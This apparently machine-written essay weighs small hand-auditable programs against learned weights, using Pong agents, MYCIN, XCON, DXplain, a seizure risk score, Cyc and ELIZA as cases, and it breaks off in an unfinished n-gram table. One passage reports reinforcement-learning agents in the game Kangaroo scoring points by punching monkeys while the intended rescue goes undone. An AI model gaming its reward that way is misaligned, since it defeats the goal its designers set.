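# How far a small, hand-auditable program can go in place of learned weights

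## What a hand-auditable core is and what the question asks

Computer scientists have long had two ways of giving a machine knowledge. One is to write a symbolic system, a program that works on explicit facts, rules or formulas whose meaning a person can read. Examples include if–then statements, flow charts and ordinary computer code. The other is to build a neural network, which consists of layers of simple units joined by weighted connections, and let a training procedure adjust the weights until the outputs are good. These learned weights are numbers that no person wrote. There are often billions of them, and hardly any has a meaning that a reader could name. The 2025 Scientific American article *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* describes how symbolic systems led the field at first and how neural networks far surpassed them in the early 2010s. Today's chatbots run on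 neural networks.

A hand-auditable core is the part of a system that decides what the system does, and it is small and clear enough for a person to read and check in full within a stated number of hours. The time limit is necessary because someone with unlimited time could check almost any program. It is still unclear how much of what learned weights do could be done by such a core instead.

### One task, two programs

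The video game Pong is about as simple as such a comparison gets. Two paddles stand at the edges of a screen, and each has to move up or down to meet a ball. *Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (2021) describes matches between the two kinds of program. A hand-written rule, with access to the exact position of everything in the game, moved the left paddle:

```
if the ball is moving toward this paddle:
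    if the ball is above the paddle, move up
    otherwise, move down
otherwise:
    move up or down at random
```

A neural network with a single hidden layer of 200 neurons moved the right paddle. For a picture of 80 by 80 pixels, such a layer would have 1.28 million incoming weights.

A reader can read and check the rule in a minute or two. It uses only the ball's position and direction and the position of its own paddle, so the opponent's paddle cannot affect it. A reader can also spot a small flaw, which is that the paddle moves down when it is exactly level with the ball. The five lines don't cover how to find the ball in a picture, because the game supplied the coordinates.

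A reader can check the network's layout, training recipe and scores, but can learn very little from the weights about which features of the picture move the paddle. When the experimenters changed the rule so that it always tracked the ball, they suspected that networks trained against it were using the opponent's paddle as a clue to the ball's position, but they had to infer this from how the networks played.

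Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, found the same fault in networks playing the Atari version of Pong. Importance maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that most affect a network's output, picked out the ball and both paddles, which looks sensible. But when the researchers made the enemy paddle invisible while it went on playing, the networks' scores fell to the level of random play. The enemy paddle follows the ball with a small delay, so their vertical positions are more than 99% correlated, and the networks had come to depend on the enemy's position instead of the ball's.

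The clue came from another type of player, whose last stage was a decision tree, a branching series of yes-or-no questions about named quantities. Its questions were about the distance between the two paddles and rarely involved the ball. The researchers removed the enemy paddle from the objects the player could use, and the revised player could handle both versions of the game.

So the readable player had the same fault as the network, and being readable helped only because someone read it. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) extended the test to simplified variants of 17 Atari games, such as a road-crossing game in which all the cars stand still. Every type of trained agent did worse on these variants. Agents like those Delfosse and colleagues built lost the least performance, about 20%, but human players adapted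 far better than any of them.

### Tables and whole numbers

Besides rules, a readable program can use a table, choosing its output by looking up the current situation in a stored list. Russell and Norvig (1995) give the standard objections in *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of their textbook. A table for chess would need about 35^100 entries, a number with 155 digits. Neither its designer nor a learning procedure would ever finish filling it in, and an agent that relied on it could not cope with unexpected changes in its surroundings. They contrast this with an enormous table of square roots to 15 decimal places, which a few lines of code can replace. The code starts with a guess z for the root of x and repeatedly subtracts (z² − x)/2z from z until z² is close enough to x.

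Size also offers a way to tell lookup from computation without reading the program. *Ruling Out Lookup Tables* points out that a table needs an entry for every case it answers, while a program that computes the answer stays the same length however many cases are tried. If a program correctly answers more cases than its bytes could store, it is not just looking them up.

Finite arithmetic means calculation with whole numbers of fixed size, which gives exactly the same result on every run. Neural networks mostly use floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits and round off the rest, so the order of additions can change the total. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gives an example in which (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. Shuffling a list of eight such numbers produced 102 different totals.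 In a commercial language model, the order of additions depends on how many requests the server is handling, which is the main reason the same question can get different answers even on settings that should rule out chance. Engineers can repair this by keeping the order the same. According to a post on OpenAI's developer forum about *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, one prompt run 1,000 times produced 80 different completions before the repair and one after it.

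### Four properties that come apart

A program may be readable, deterministic (the same input always gives the same output), small, or written by hand. We can infer little about the other properties from any one of them, so it is safer to keep the four separate. People in this debate often use "symbolic", "simple" and "transparent" as if they meant the same thing.

The Pong rule is readable, small and hand-written, but it is not deterministic, because the paddle moves at random while the ball travels away. The repaired language model is deterministic but no more readable than before. Cyc, a database of common sense that Doug Lenat started in 1984, holds more than 25 million axioms, according to Scientific American. A person can read any one of them but could not check them all. A shorter program is also not always easier to maintain. Weng (2026), in *Learning Beyond Gradients*, contrasts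 a 500-line program, whose clean divisions and good tests may make it easy to maintain, with an 80-line program in which every line affects every other.

An algorithm can write a readable program. Delfosse and colleagues trained a small network, then used an algorithm to copy its behaviour into their decision tree. A network's weights can also be set without training. In *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025) built networks by hand for two small artificial languages, one of nested sums and one a toy fragment of English, and chose the weights so that the predictions matched the true probabilities. When they started ordinary training from exact networks for three simpler languages, it moved the weights away from the exact solution. *Mastering Symbolic Operations* describes a related method, in which modules with purpose-made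 weights carry out rules inside a language model.

We can also trust a component without understanding its insides if someone has tested it on every possible input. *Neural Bignum ALU*, a contestant's entry to a 2026 challenge in modular arithmetic, includes a network of about 10.7 million weights that multiplies two numbers and gives the remainder after division by a prime below 256. There are 54 such primes, and each prime p allows p × p pairs of remainders, which makes 995,777 cases. The contestant ran all of them and found no error. Another entry, *Uniform-Transition Learned Modular Arithmetic*, turns its learned weights into complete tables of 15,387 cells, all of which match their specification. Exhaustive testing only works when there are few possible inputs, and a picture of a Pong screen already has far too many possible values.

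### Where learning and search come in

Someone can use learned weights to build a system (authoring time) that then acts without them (run time). The Pong rule involves no learning at either stage.

Learning only at authoring time has become common with coding agents, which are language models with tools that let them write, run and revise programs by themselves. Weng had a coding agent write programs for the Atari game Breakout and other tasks, and these programs run without a neural network. Each program is a code policy, meaning a policy written as an ordinary program that runs without calling a language model. A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose its next action from what it has observed.

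A neurosymbolic hybrid still uses a neural network at run time, but only in one component. The computer scientist Jiayuan Mao used a network to recognise objects in a scene and a symbolic algorithm to answer questions about them, such as whether the rubber object is behind the green one. She told Nature, in an article that Scientific American reprinted, that a network alone would need 700,000 training examples to reach 99% accuracy, and that the hybrid needs a tenth as many.

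Finally, learned weights may produce the entire answer while a separate, readable program checks it, as when a network writes a mathematical proof and a small program verifies each step. Auditing the checker can then establish that it accepts no faulty proof, but not that the network will ever produce a valid one.

Reinforcement learning is the usual way to train a network for games and robots. The policy starts out acting roughly at random. The environment returns a reward, such as plus one when the opponent misses the ball and minus one when the player does. After each batch of play, an algorithm shifts the weights slightly to make actions that tended to precede high rewards more likely. Nobody marks individual actions as right or wrong, so training takes a lot of play. Delfosse and colleagues trained each agent on 20 million frames. The resulting policy also fits the reward as written,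 even if that differs from the intended goal. In the game Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo should climb to rescue her joey, but punching monkeys on the bottom floor earns more points, and the trained agents tended to stay there and punch.

A program can also gain skill without learning by searching at run time. Before each action, it uses a model of what its actions would lead to, tries many possible continuations, scores the results, and takes the first action of the best one. Chess programs have worked this way for decades. Weng's coding agent wrote a similar program for a simulated four-legged robot. A fixed rhythmic gait supplies the default movement, and at every step the program tries dozens of short corrections in a physics simulator, applies only the first part of the best one, and searches again. An auditor can check the gait, the scoring and the search procedure, but the resulting movement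 isn't written anywhere in the code and would be hard to predict without running the program.

### Counting everything

The walking program also depends on its simulator, a substantial piece of software. Moving a program's contents elsewhere can make it look small. Measuring description length avoids this problem. It is the number of bytes needed to write down everything a system uses: code, tables, constants and any weights.

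The measure comes from a principle for choosing between models. In the notation of Abudy and colleagues, the best hypothesis H about some data D is the one that minimises

|H| + |D:H|

where |H| is the length of the hypothesis and |D:H| is the length of the data once the hypothesis is available to help encode them. A model that has memorised its data makes the second term tiny and pays for it in the first.

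Compression contests have had to work out what this means in practice. The Hutter Prize rewards people who shrink a one-gigabyte extract of Wikipedia, and it counts the decompression program as well as the compressed file. Otherwise, as its *Human Knowledge Compression Contest* explains, a contestant could submit an empty file with a one-gigabyte "decompressor" that prints the text. Tables stored in a program therefore count toward its size. Constants have to count too, because a single number with enough digits could encode an entire library. Abudy and colleagues therefore measure a constant by the length of its simplest fraction, so 0.1, or 1/10, adds less than 0.02234, or 1117/50,000. Mahoney's *Rules for the Large Text Compression Benchmark* also counts dictionaries, configuration files and any software library that does not normally come with the operating system. By that standard the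 robot's physics simulator would count. Networks can compete under the same kind of rule. OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us* describes a 2026 contest to train the best language model whose code and weights together fit into 16 megabytes. The contest's list of questions and answers, *What exactly counts toward the 16MB artifact size?*, requires any outside data that the model needs to fit into the same 16,000,000 bytes.

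Description length can mislead in two ways as a measure of how easy a system is to audit. First, it can leave out learned weights. The Hutter Prize lets contestants submit short code for an untrained network that learns as it reads the text, so its millions of weights aren't counted. But those weights exist by the time the system acts, and nobody has read them. Second, counting raw weights can overstate a network's description length. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) notes that many networks compress well, and that while a program's length is easy to compute, there is no equally clear measure of the complexity of the function a network computes.

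### Three questions in one

Whether a hand-auditable core can take the place of learned weights is really three questions.

1. How well do such programs perform? The fair comparison uses a held-out test, meaning cases that neither the builder nor the program saw during development.

2. Over how wide a range of tasks do they perform that well? Coverage, the share of cases that a system answers at all, belongs under this heading, because a program can be right whenever it answers and seldom answer.

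3. Can people still audit the programs at the size this takes? Byte counts help here, but only audit experiments, in which people look for faults in real code, can show what a reader catches.

The Pong rule plays a decent game and takes a minute to audit, but it is useless for anything else. A thousand rules of that size, plus some code to choose between them, might handle many more tasks, but auditing them all together would be a different task from auditing one rule.

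People who want such a core hope that a reader could work out beforehand what the system will do in a given situation. They also hope it could be repaired by hand, like the Pong player that improved when its makers deleted one object. A third attraction is assurance. The computer scientist Brandon Colelough told Nature, in the article that Scientific American reprinted, that transparent symbolic methods might suit high-risk uses such as military or medical decisions, where people find it hard to trust a network. In a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the vast majority of members who answered thought neural networks alone would not be enough to match human intelligence, and most of them expected symbolic methods to play a large part. These answers support hybrids, but they are little evidence of whether the symbolic part could be small.

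Others expect the attempt to fail. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued in his 2019 essay on the "bitter lesson" that methods which rely on data and computing power keep overtaking those built on hand-made knowledge, and he still thinks that adding hand-crafted parts is probably a mistake. A related theorem shows that a program able to learn to predict every sequence up to a given complexity must itself be about that complex. The roboticist Leslie Kaelbling worries that rules lose accuracy in subjects full of exceptions. Rules are also hard to maintain. Weng describes how a rule that fixes one case breaks another, until nobody dares to delete anything. He believes that coding agents have made this maintenance manageable, but even he cannot imagine one writing plain Python, with no neural network, that solves ImageNet, a standard test of recognising what is in a photograph.

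## Expert systems for medicine and computer configuration

An expert system is a program that applies if–then rules taken from human specialists. Stanford researchers built one of the best known, MYCIN, in the 1970s to advise doctors on antibiotics for blood infections. They later extended it to meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain. Doctors often have to choose drugs for these illnesses before a laboratory identifies the bacterium, so MYCIN had to work with incomplete and uncertain evidence.

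### How MYCIN reached a conclusion

MYCIN had 200 rules when Shortliffe (1976), in *Details of the Consultation System*, described it, and almost 500 by 1978. A rule has a premise, which is a list of conditions that must all hold, and a conclusion. In plain words, Rule 37 is:

```
if the organism's identity is still uncertain
and it is gram-negative (a result of a standard dye test)
and it is rod-shaped
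and it is aerobic (it grows in air)
then conclude, with certainty factor 0.8,
     that it belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae
```

The Enterobacteriaceae are a family of bacteria that includes *E. coli*. A certainty factor is a number from −1 (definitely false) to +1 (definitely true) that shows how strongly the premise supports the conclusion.

MYCIN used backward chaining: it started from the question to be settled and worked back to the facts. Shortliffe's version could reason about 65 kinds of fact, such as an organism's shape or a patient's allergies, and for each kind it stored a list of the rules that could establish it. To settle an organism's family, it went through that list and tried to establish each rule's conditions. An unknown condition became a new question with its own list of rules. For plain laboratory results, or when no rule helped, MYCIN asked the doctor. Its questions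 to the doctor therefore depended on earlier answers. In a transcript at SAILDART (1981), an archive of files from Stanford's AI laboratory, the doctor confirms that the patient has had headaches and abnormal neurological signs, and MYCIN then links the spinal-fluid cultures with meningitis.

Suppose the doctor is certain that an organism is gram-negative and rod-shaped but doesn't know whether it grows in air. MYCIN looks for rules about that. Say it finds two that apply (both invented here for the arithmetic), and they support "aerobic" with factors of 0.6 and 0.5. Two positive factors x and y for the same conclusion combine as

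x + y(1 − x)

which here gives 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8. The second rule closes half of the gap that the first one left, and the order of the rules makes no difference. MYCIN then returns to Rule 37. A premise is only as strong as its weakest condition, in this case 0.8, and multiplying by the rule's own factor gives 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 for the Enterobacteriaceae. With only the first of the two invented rules, the result would have been 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. MYCIN ignored any rule whose premise came to 0.2 or less.

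Some of the rules are easy to follow. Rule 60 ranks five drugs for the bacterium *Bacteroides*, with clindamycin and chloramphenicol tied for first at 0.99. Rule 145 excludes clindamycin and several other drugs when the patient has meningitis. A reader can work out from these two rules that chloramphenicol ranks first for *Bacteroides* meningitis.

MYCIN's certainty factors are harder to justify. According to *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, its developers first tried to treat them as probabilities, then gradually gave up on a purely probabilistic reading. One difficulty is that the formula treats each rule as separate evidence. If the rules with factors of 0.6 and 0.5 both depend on the same laboratory observation, a total of 0.8 is too high, and a reader looking at either rule alone would not notice. Certainty factors still became the standard way of handling uncertainty in rule-based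 systems, according to *The Certainty Factor Model*. In *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks*, Heckerman and MYCIN co-creator Shortliffe later described the method's limitations and argued for belief networks, which are diagrams of how facts depend on one another, with probabilities attached.

### MYCIN against physicians

The best test of MYCIN's advice was blinded. In *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979) asked a physician who did not know the program's methods or its meningitis rules to choose ten difficult meningitis cases from a county hospital. The ten had to include tuberculous, fungal, viral and bacterial infections. The researchers ran MYCIN unchanged on written summaries of the cases and gave the same summaries to five infectious-disease specialists on the Stanford faculty, a research fellow, a resident (a doctor in training) and a medical student.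 All eight could consult any book and take as long as they liked. The treatments the patients had actually received made a tenth set of prescriptions.

Eight specialists from other institutions then judged all 100 prescriptions. They did not know who had written them or that one of the prescribers was a program. Each judge first decided on a treatment, then rated every prescription as equivalent to it, an acceptable alternative, or unacceptable.

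| Prescriber | Ratings of "equivalent" or "acceptable" | Cases (of 10) acceptable to most judges | Cases in which the drugs missed a treatable germ |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 65% | 7 | 0 |
| Research fellow | 60% | 5 | 1 |
| Treatment actually given | 57.5% | 7 | 0 |
| Five faculty specialists (average) | 55.5% | 4.4 | 0.4 |
| Resident | 45% | 3 | 1 |
| Medical student | 30% | 1 | 3 |

The highest-rated faculty member scored 62.5%, two ratings out of 80 behind MYCIN. The ratings suggest that MYCIN was about as good as the best specialists. They do not establish that it was better, because the significant difference Yu and colleagues found was among all ten prescribers, including the student. MYCIN also used drugs sparingly. Neither MYCIN nor the doctors who had treated the patients missed a treatable germ, but the doctors gave two or three drugs in eight of the cases, and in six of those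 one drug or none would have been enough.

Nobody came close to 100% because the judges disagreed. In one case, MYCIN and four of the judges chose penicillin. The other four judges wanted a second drug as well until the laboratory had identified the organism, and they marked penicillin alone as unacceptable.

This was a proper held-out test, although ten cases is very few. People also did much of the work by examining the patients, picking out what mattered, writing it down and entering it as answers to MYCIN's questions. MYCIN never went into routine clinical use, so there is no record of its performance on an ordinary ward.

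### XCON at Digital Equipment Corporation

Expert systems have a better record of daily use in computer manufacturing. Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) let customers choose the parts for their VAX computers from a long list, so nearly every order was different. Some orders lacked essential parts or combined parts that would not work together. DEC tried several times to write a conventional program to check orders, but failed. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University then built an expert system for the job, R1, which DEC renamed XCON.

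XCON took an order, added whatever was missing, and drew diagrams showing where each of about 90 components should go. McDermott (1980) estimated in *R1* that the work required over 3,300 facts about 420 components, such as a part's voltage or number of ports. He also gathered 480 rules from DEC's experts, of which 96 determined when to begin a part of the job and 384 determined how to extend a partial layout.

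Unlike MYCIN, which reasoned backward from a question, XCON worked forward from the order. At each step it found the rules whose conditions matched the layout so far and applied one of them. If two rules matched and one was a special case of the other, it applied the more specific one. An order typically took about 1,000 steps with three possible paths at each, and the rules were detailed enough that XCON hardly ever had to undo a step.

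The rules could be intricate. *Configuring the Computer System*, a set of University of Auckland course notes, includes a rule with 14 conditions for putting a certain type of disk drive in the top of a cabinet. One condition excludes five computer models, and another requires that there is no waiting drive of the same type with a controller closer to the processor.

DEC tested XCON in late 1979 on its 50 most recent orders. Six experts checked the output, spending eight hours on the first order, two on the second and about an hour on each of the rest. McDermott reports in *The Formative Years* that they found 12 mistakes, all but two of which concerned details finer than human configurers normally worked out. The experts judged XCON good enough to use. But McDermott and a DEC engineer repaired the faults after every ten orders, so the later orders went through a corrected program and the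 test was not fully held out.

People at DEC expected that XCON would soon configure at least 90% of orders correctly. But between May and December 1980, factory staff filed problem reports on about 40% of orders. The causes were split fairly evenly among wrong component data, wrong rules, missing rules, wrong input, and complaints that turned out to be mistaken. If the split was exactly even, wrong or missing rules affected about 16% of orders. McDermott attributed the problems to XCON having processed only a tiny fraction of the possible orders when it passed its test.

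XCON got much better, and by 1986 it had processed 80,000 orders with 95–98% accuracy, according to Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon*. That page and Time's *Putting Knowledge to Work* both put the savings at $25 million a year. According to the Auckland notes, DEC itself claimed that the system saved about $40 million a year by avoiding mistakes, after costing many millions to develop. These figures are unaudited estimates, but DEC kept paying for XCON for years, which is good evidence that it was worth having.

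### The knowledge acquisition bottleneck

| Date | Approximate number of XCON rules |
|---|---|
| April 1979 | 250 |
| September 1979 | 750 |
| June 1980, after a rewrite | 500 |
| December 1980 | 850 |
| 1984 | 2,500 |
| 1987 | 6,200 |
| September 1988 | 10,129 |

The 250-rule prototype could already configure simple orders. McDermott guessed that it had about half the knowledge it needed, but the number of rules tripled in the next five months because special situations required twice as much knowledge as the basic task.

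The experts shared what they could. They could describe the main stages of their work but could not list the hundreds of details of each stage, and they usually remembered a detail only when they saw XCON get it wrong. McDermott would show an expert some output, the expert would object, and their conversation would produce several new rules. For two parts of the task, the experts swore that they had told him everything, but they had not. Getting knowledge out of people is the slow part of building an expert system, a problem known as the knowledge acquisition bottleneck.

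The number of rules is only a rough guide to how much knowledge a system contains. When McDermott's team rewrote XCON in 1980, the new version could do more with a third fewer rules. The team dropped about 100 unnecessary rules that had tested for the end of a subtask, and eliminated about 150 more by removing repetition, generalising rules and simplifying strategies. McDermott thought that adding knowledge piece by piece had made the program convoluted and harder to understand, and that it would need rewriting again.

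In the second half of 1980, when XCON was still fairly small, the team added about 250 rules for new abilities, such as planning the layout of a computer room, and hardly had to edit the existing ones. McDermott took this as support for the claim that rule-based programs can grow gradually. By 1987, however, about half of XCON's 6,200 rules changed every year, and DEC was writing a successor in a new rule language because XCON had become so hard to change.

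That amounts to around 3,100 altered rules a year, or 12 every working day. A reviewer who spent five minutes on each would need about 260 hours a year to read the changes. Reading them one at a time would not be enough, because the more specific rule takes precedence, so a new rule can override an old one whose text hasn't changed.

Maintenance also took skilled people. DEC planned a group of 12 to maintain the program, and each maintainer needed about three months to learn its rule language. *R1 And Beyond*, an account by DEC employee Polit, describes the company's later training scheme, a 14-week course followed by a nine-month apprenticeship. Weng believes coding agents have now reduced the staffing and training that such maintenance requires.

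Expert systems also tend to be brittle, meaning they work well on familiar cases but fail abruptly, often without warning, on cases their builders did not foresee. The wave of problem reports in 1980 is one example. Another problem arose even though XCON worked as McDermott had designed it. About a fifth of orders arrived incomplete, and XCON filled in the missing parts. But the factories wanted to start building with the parts the customer had ordered while someone phoned about the others, so they could not use XCON's diagrams for those orders. XCON had no rules about how a factory deals with customers. A manager had to point out the problem, and fixing it took less than a month of one person's work. Lenat started Cyc partly in the hope that a large store of common sense would make programs less brittle.

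### DXplain against language models

Some medical expert systems are still in use. Massachusetts General Hospital developed DXplain in the 1980s and has kept adding to it. A doctor enters a patient's symptoms, signs and test results, and DXplain returns a ranked list of diseases that could explain them. It covers more than 2,680 diseases and 6,100 findings, with hundreds of thousands of entries describing how they are related. A doctor can click on any diagnosis to see which findings support it, but checking the whole system would take more than 3,000 hours, even with only 200,000 entries at one minute each.

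*Dedicated AI Expert System vs Generative AI With Large Language Model* (Feldman, Hoffer and colleagues, JAMA Network Open, 2025) compared DXplain with GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 on 36 difficult cases based on real patients. The cases appeared to be unpublished, so the language models were unlikely to have seen them in training, and DXplain's developers had not used them to build the system. The researchers gave the language models the text of each case and asked for at least 25 diagnoses in order of likelihood. DXplain accepts only terms from its own vocabulary, so three physicians marked up the findings in each case and two of the researchers translated them into those terms. The table shows in how many cases the right diagnosis was among the top 25.

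| System | Without laboratory results | With laboratory results |
|---|---|---|
| DXplain, given all findings | 20 of 36 (56%) | 26 of 36 (72%) |
| GPT-4 | 15 of 36 (42%) | 23 of 36 (64%) |
| Gemini 1.5 | 14 of 36 (39%) | 21 of 36 (58%) |

None of the differences between DXplain and the language models was statistically significant. Including the right diagnosis in the top 25 is also an easy standard. With laboratory results, DXplain put it in the top five in 14 cases, compared with 13 for GPT-4 and 8 for Gemini. The researchers work at the laboratory that makes DXplain, and physicians read the cases for DXplain, whereas the language models read the cases themselves. Still, the study shows that a system of explicit medical knowledge could at least keep up with general language models of early 2024 on hard cases.

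DXplain missed nine cases in every version of the test, although all 36 diagnoses were in its knowledge base, and Feldman and colleagues could often find out why. The entry for one blood disorder lacked a relevant protein. In another case, DXplain counted the patient's three weeks of chest pain too heavily against aortic dissection, a tear in the body's main artery. A maintainer can correct either fault by editing an entry. Other misses are harder to fix. When a rare disease produces only vague signs such as fever and chills, DXplain favours the common diseases that also cause them.

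At least one of the language models listed the right diagnosis in six of the nine cases that DXplain missed. Together the three systems listed it in 33 of the 36 cases, which is a good argument for using language models and expert systems together.

Feldman and colleagues tested language models from March 2024, which OpenAI and Google have replaced several times since, so DXplain's lead of three to six cases is weak evidence of how it would compare with today's models. In 2026, *Evaluation of large language models in a pulmonology outpatient clinic* compared three language models, but not DXplain, on 120 patients with lung complaints. ChatGPT-5.2 agreed with the reference diagnosis in 65% of cases, Microsoft Copilot in 63% and Gemini 3 Flash in 48%, while the physicians' primary diagnosis agreed in 91%. We can't compare these percentages with DXplain's, because the patients were different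 and matching with a single diagnosis is harder than including the correct one in a list of 25. A fair comparison would test DXplain and current models on the same unpublished cases.

### A seizure score that fits on a card

The builders of MYCIN and XCON got their rules by questioning experts. An algorithm can also produce a readable program by fitting it to data, if it is limited to very simple results such as risk scores. *Interactivity and Transparency in Medical Risk Assessment with Supersparse Linear Integer Models* (2019) describes them as simple models that people use by adding and subtracting a few numbers.

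The 2HELPS2B score estimates how likely a hospital patient is to have a seizure. *Adult Critical Care Electroencephalography Monitoring for Seizures* explains that most seizures in intensive care cause no convulsions. Staff therefore need an electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of the brain's electrical activity, to detect them. Continuous recording finds more seizures than short sessions, but it requires equipment and trained staff that many hospitals lack. A score based on the first part of a recording can help doctors decide how long to continue recording.

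Struck and colleagues built 2HELPS2B in 2017 with RiskSLIM, a method that *Learning Optimized Risk Scores* (2016) sets out in full. RiskSLIM looks for the set of whole-number points that minimises

average of log(1 + e^(−ys)) + C × (number of items used)

where s is a patient's total, including a fixed starting value, and y is +1 for patients who had a seizure and −1 for those who did not. The first term is large when the score is confidently wrong. The second charges a price C for every item on the card, so an item stays only if it improves the predictions enough. A simpler method would be to fit ordinary decimal weights and round them, but rounding can spoil a good fit. RiskSLIM searches among the whole numbers directly.

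| Item | Points |
|---|---|
| Any repeating EEG pattern faster than two cycles per second | 1 |
| Isolated epileptic-type spikes or sharp waves | 1 |
| Repeating discharges or slow waves on one side of the brain, or discharges on both sides independently | 1 |
| Fast, rhythmic or sharp activity on top of a repeating pattern | 1 |
| An earlier seizure | 1 |
| Brief bursts of rhythmic discharges | 2 |

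| Total | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 or 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of seizure | under 5% | 12% | 27% | 50% | 73% | 88% | 95% or more |

The risks follow from the formula 1/(1 + e^(3 − total)), so each point multiplies the odds of a seizure by about 2.7.

For example, a patient who had a seizure before reaching the hospital gets one point. If the EEG shows sharp discharges over the left side of the brain, recurring 2.5 times a second, the patient gets a second point because they are on one side and a third for their speed. The total of 3 corresponds to an estimated risk of 50%. A brief rhythmic burst later in the recording would raise the total to 5 and the risk to 88%. A nurse could check all this in under a minute.

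Using 5,427 EEG recordings, Struck and colleagues reported an area under the curve of 0.819, which means that a randomly chosen patient who had a seizure would score higher than one who did not about 82% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. The predicted risks differed from the observed rates by 2.7 percentage points on average. Hsiao, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Seizure Risk from Routine Electroencephalographs in Medical Intensive Care Units*, later applied the score to 670 routine EEGs from a hospital in Taiwan. Seizures were especially frequent among patients with brief rhythmic discharges, which is consistent with the two points the score gives for these discharges. But the patients were a selected group, since doctors had ordered more than three quarters of the EEGs because of seizures or unexplained changes in consciousness.

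*Association of the 2HELPS2B Score With Impaired Recovery of Consciousness* (2026) examines whether the score is also related to recovery and to death in hospital. Finding more seizures does not necessarily save lives. In a Swiss trial with 364 patients, continuous EEG detected more seizures than two 20-minute recordings, but mortality after six months was similar.

A reader can check the sums from the card alone but needs patient data to judge whether brief bursts should score two points or one. Recognising those bursts in a noisy EEG trace also takes a trained specialist.

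## Common sense, language and images: Cyc, word-count tables and text compression

MYCIN could choose a drug for meningitis, but it had no rules about everyday facts, such as that a patient must be awake to swallow a pill. Doug Lenat built Cyc to fill gaps like this. His earlier programs had made discoveries by applying rules of thumb, but according to a copy of Yuxi Liu's essay on Cyc at neonvagabond.xyz, they always stalled once they had exhausted their initial rules. He therefore set out to write down common sense by hand, and predicted that Cyc would eventually have enough of it to learn the rest by reading.

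### Cyc

Most of the knowledge Lenat wanted to record is too obvious to appear in any encyclopedia. *CYC* (Lenat, 1995) gives examples: people can't remember events that haven't happened yet, and half a lump of peanut butter is still a lump of peanut butter, but half a table is not a table.

Cyc stores each such fact as an assertion in CycL, a formal language based on logic. In simplified form, three assertions might be:

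```
(isa Fido Dog)              Fido is a dog
(genls Dog Mammal)          every dog is a mammal
(implies (and (isa ?x ?kind)
              (genls ?kind ?wider))
         (isa ?x ?wider))   a member of a kind also belongs
                            to any wider kind
```

The terms with question marks are variables. If ?x is Fido, ?kind is Dog and ?wider is Mammal, both conditions of the third assertion hold, so Fido is a mammal.

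Common-sense statements can contradict each other. For example, Sherlock Holmes lives in Baker Street, but no such person ever lived there. Lenat's team handled this by dividing Cyc into contexts called microtheories. Assertions in one microtheory should agree with each other but may contradict those in another. A narrow microtheory inherits assertions from broader ones, so one about detective stories need not repeat that people eat only when awake.

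Cyc's inference engine, the program that draws conclusions, uses many specialised modules because trying every combination of millions of assertions would take far too long. Each module has its own algorithm, and Cyc gives priority to those that can make progress on part of the question. One module might only follow chains of "isa" and "genls" links.

By 1995, Cyc had about 100,000 concepts and a million hand-written axioms, which had taken about 100 person-years, or roughly 12 minutes per axiom. Liu, in *Cyc*, puts the project's totals after 40 years at 30 million rules, 2,000 person-years and $200 million.

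It is much harder to find out what all this achieved. Liu concludes that there is no evidence that Cyc has general intelligence, and partly blames the secrecy of Cycorp, the company that develops it. Lenat's prediction about learning from text did not come true. *Project Halo* (Friedland and colleagues, 2004) describes one of the few outside tests, the Halo pilot. Three teams, including one from Cycorp, each translated 70 pages of a chemistry syllabus into a formal language, and their programs then answered exam questions the teams had not seen. All three programs did about as well as the median human candidate. The other two teams did not use Cyc, so the exam gives little reason to think that Cyc's store of common sense helped.

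Cyc's supporters point to commercial uses. In MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016), a company selling the technology described a system that would let doctors search for patients in ordinary English and would explain each match. The company also said that Cyc had found a possible case of insider dealing by inferring that two people knew each other, because an organisational chart showed they had once sat next to each other. These are a seller's anecdotes, with no count of the cases Cyc missed or the innocent people it flagged.

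At one minute each, reading all 30 million assertions would take 500,000 hours, or 250 years of full-time work. An auditor can still check a single answer by reading the chain of assertions behind it, and in the insider-dealing case could see that the conclusion rested on a seating plan. This is an advantage over a neural network, but the check is possible only after Cyc has answered. To predict an answer, a reader would also have to know which other assertions might apply, which microtheories are in force and what is missing.

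### Language by rule

Much cruder programs can produce passable conversation. Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT published ELIZA in 1966, and its best-known script imitated a psychotherapist. It looked for keywords in what the user typed and rearranged the user's own words into a reply. A rule in this style is:

```
pattern:  (anything) I need (something)
reply:    What would it mean to you if you got (something)?
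swaps:    my -> your,  me -> you,  I -> you
```

If someone types "I think I need my brother's advice", ELIZA replies "What would it mean to you if you got your brother's advice?" The reply is apt, although nothing in the program represents brothers or advice. "I need not worry" produces "What would it mean to you if you got not worry?" If no pattern matches, ELIZA uses a stock phrase such as "Please go on".

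This was enough to fool some people even in the 2020s. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, had judges chat with a person and a program for five minutes and then decide which was the person. The judges chose ELIZA 23% of the time, GPT-4o 21% of the time, and GPT-4.5 73% of the time when it was told to play a particular character. ELIZA's score mostly reflects how little a program needs to do in a short chat. As a therapist, ELIZA could keep turning the conversation back to the patient, but it could not have answered a question about chemistry.

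### Language by table

An n-gram model needs no hand-written rules about language. It is a table of how often each word follows the n − 1 words before it. Take two sentences: "the nurse read the chart" and "the nurse closed the door". With n = 2, the table is:

| Previous word | Next word (count) |
|---|---|
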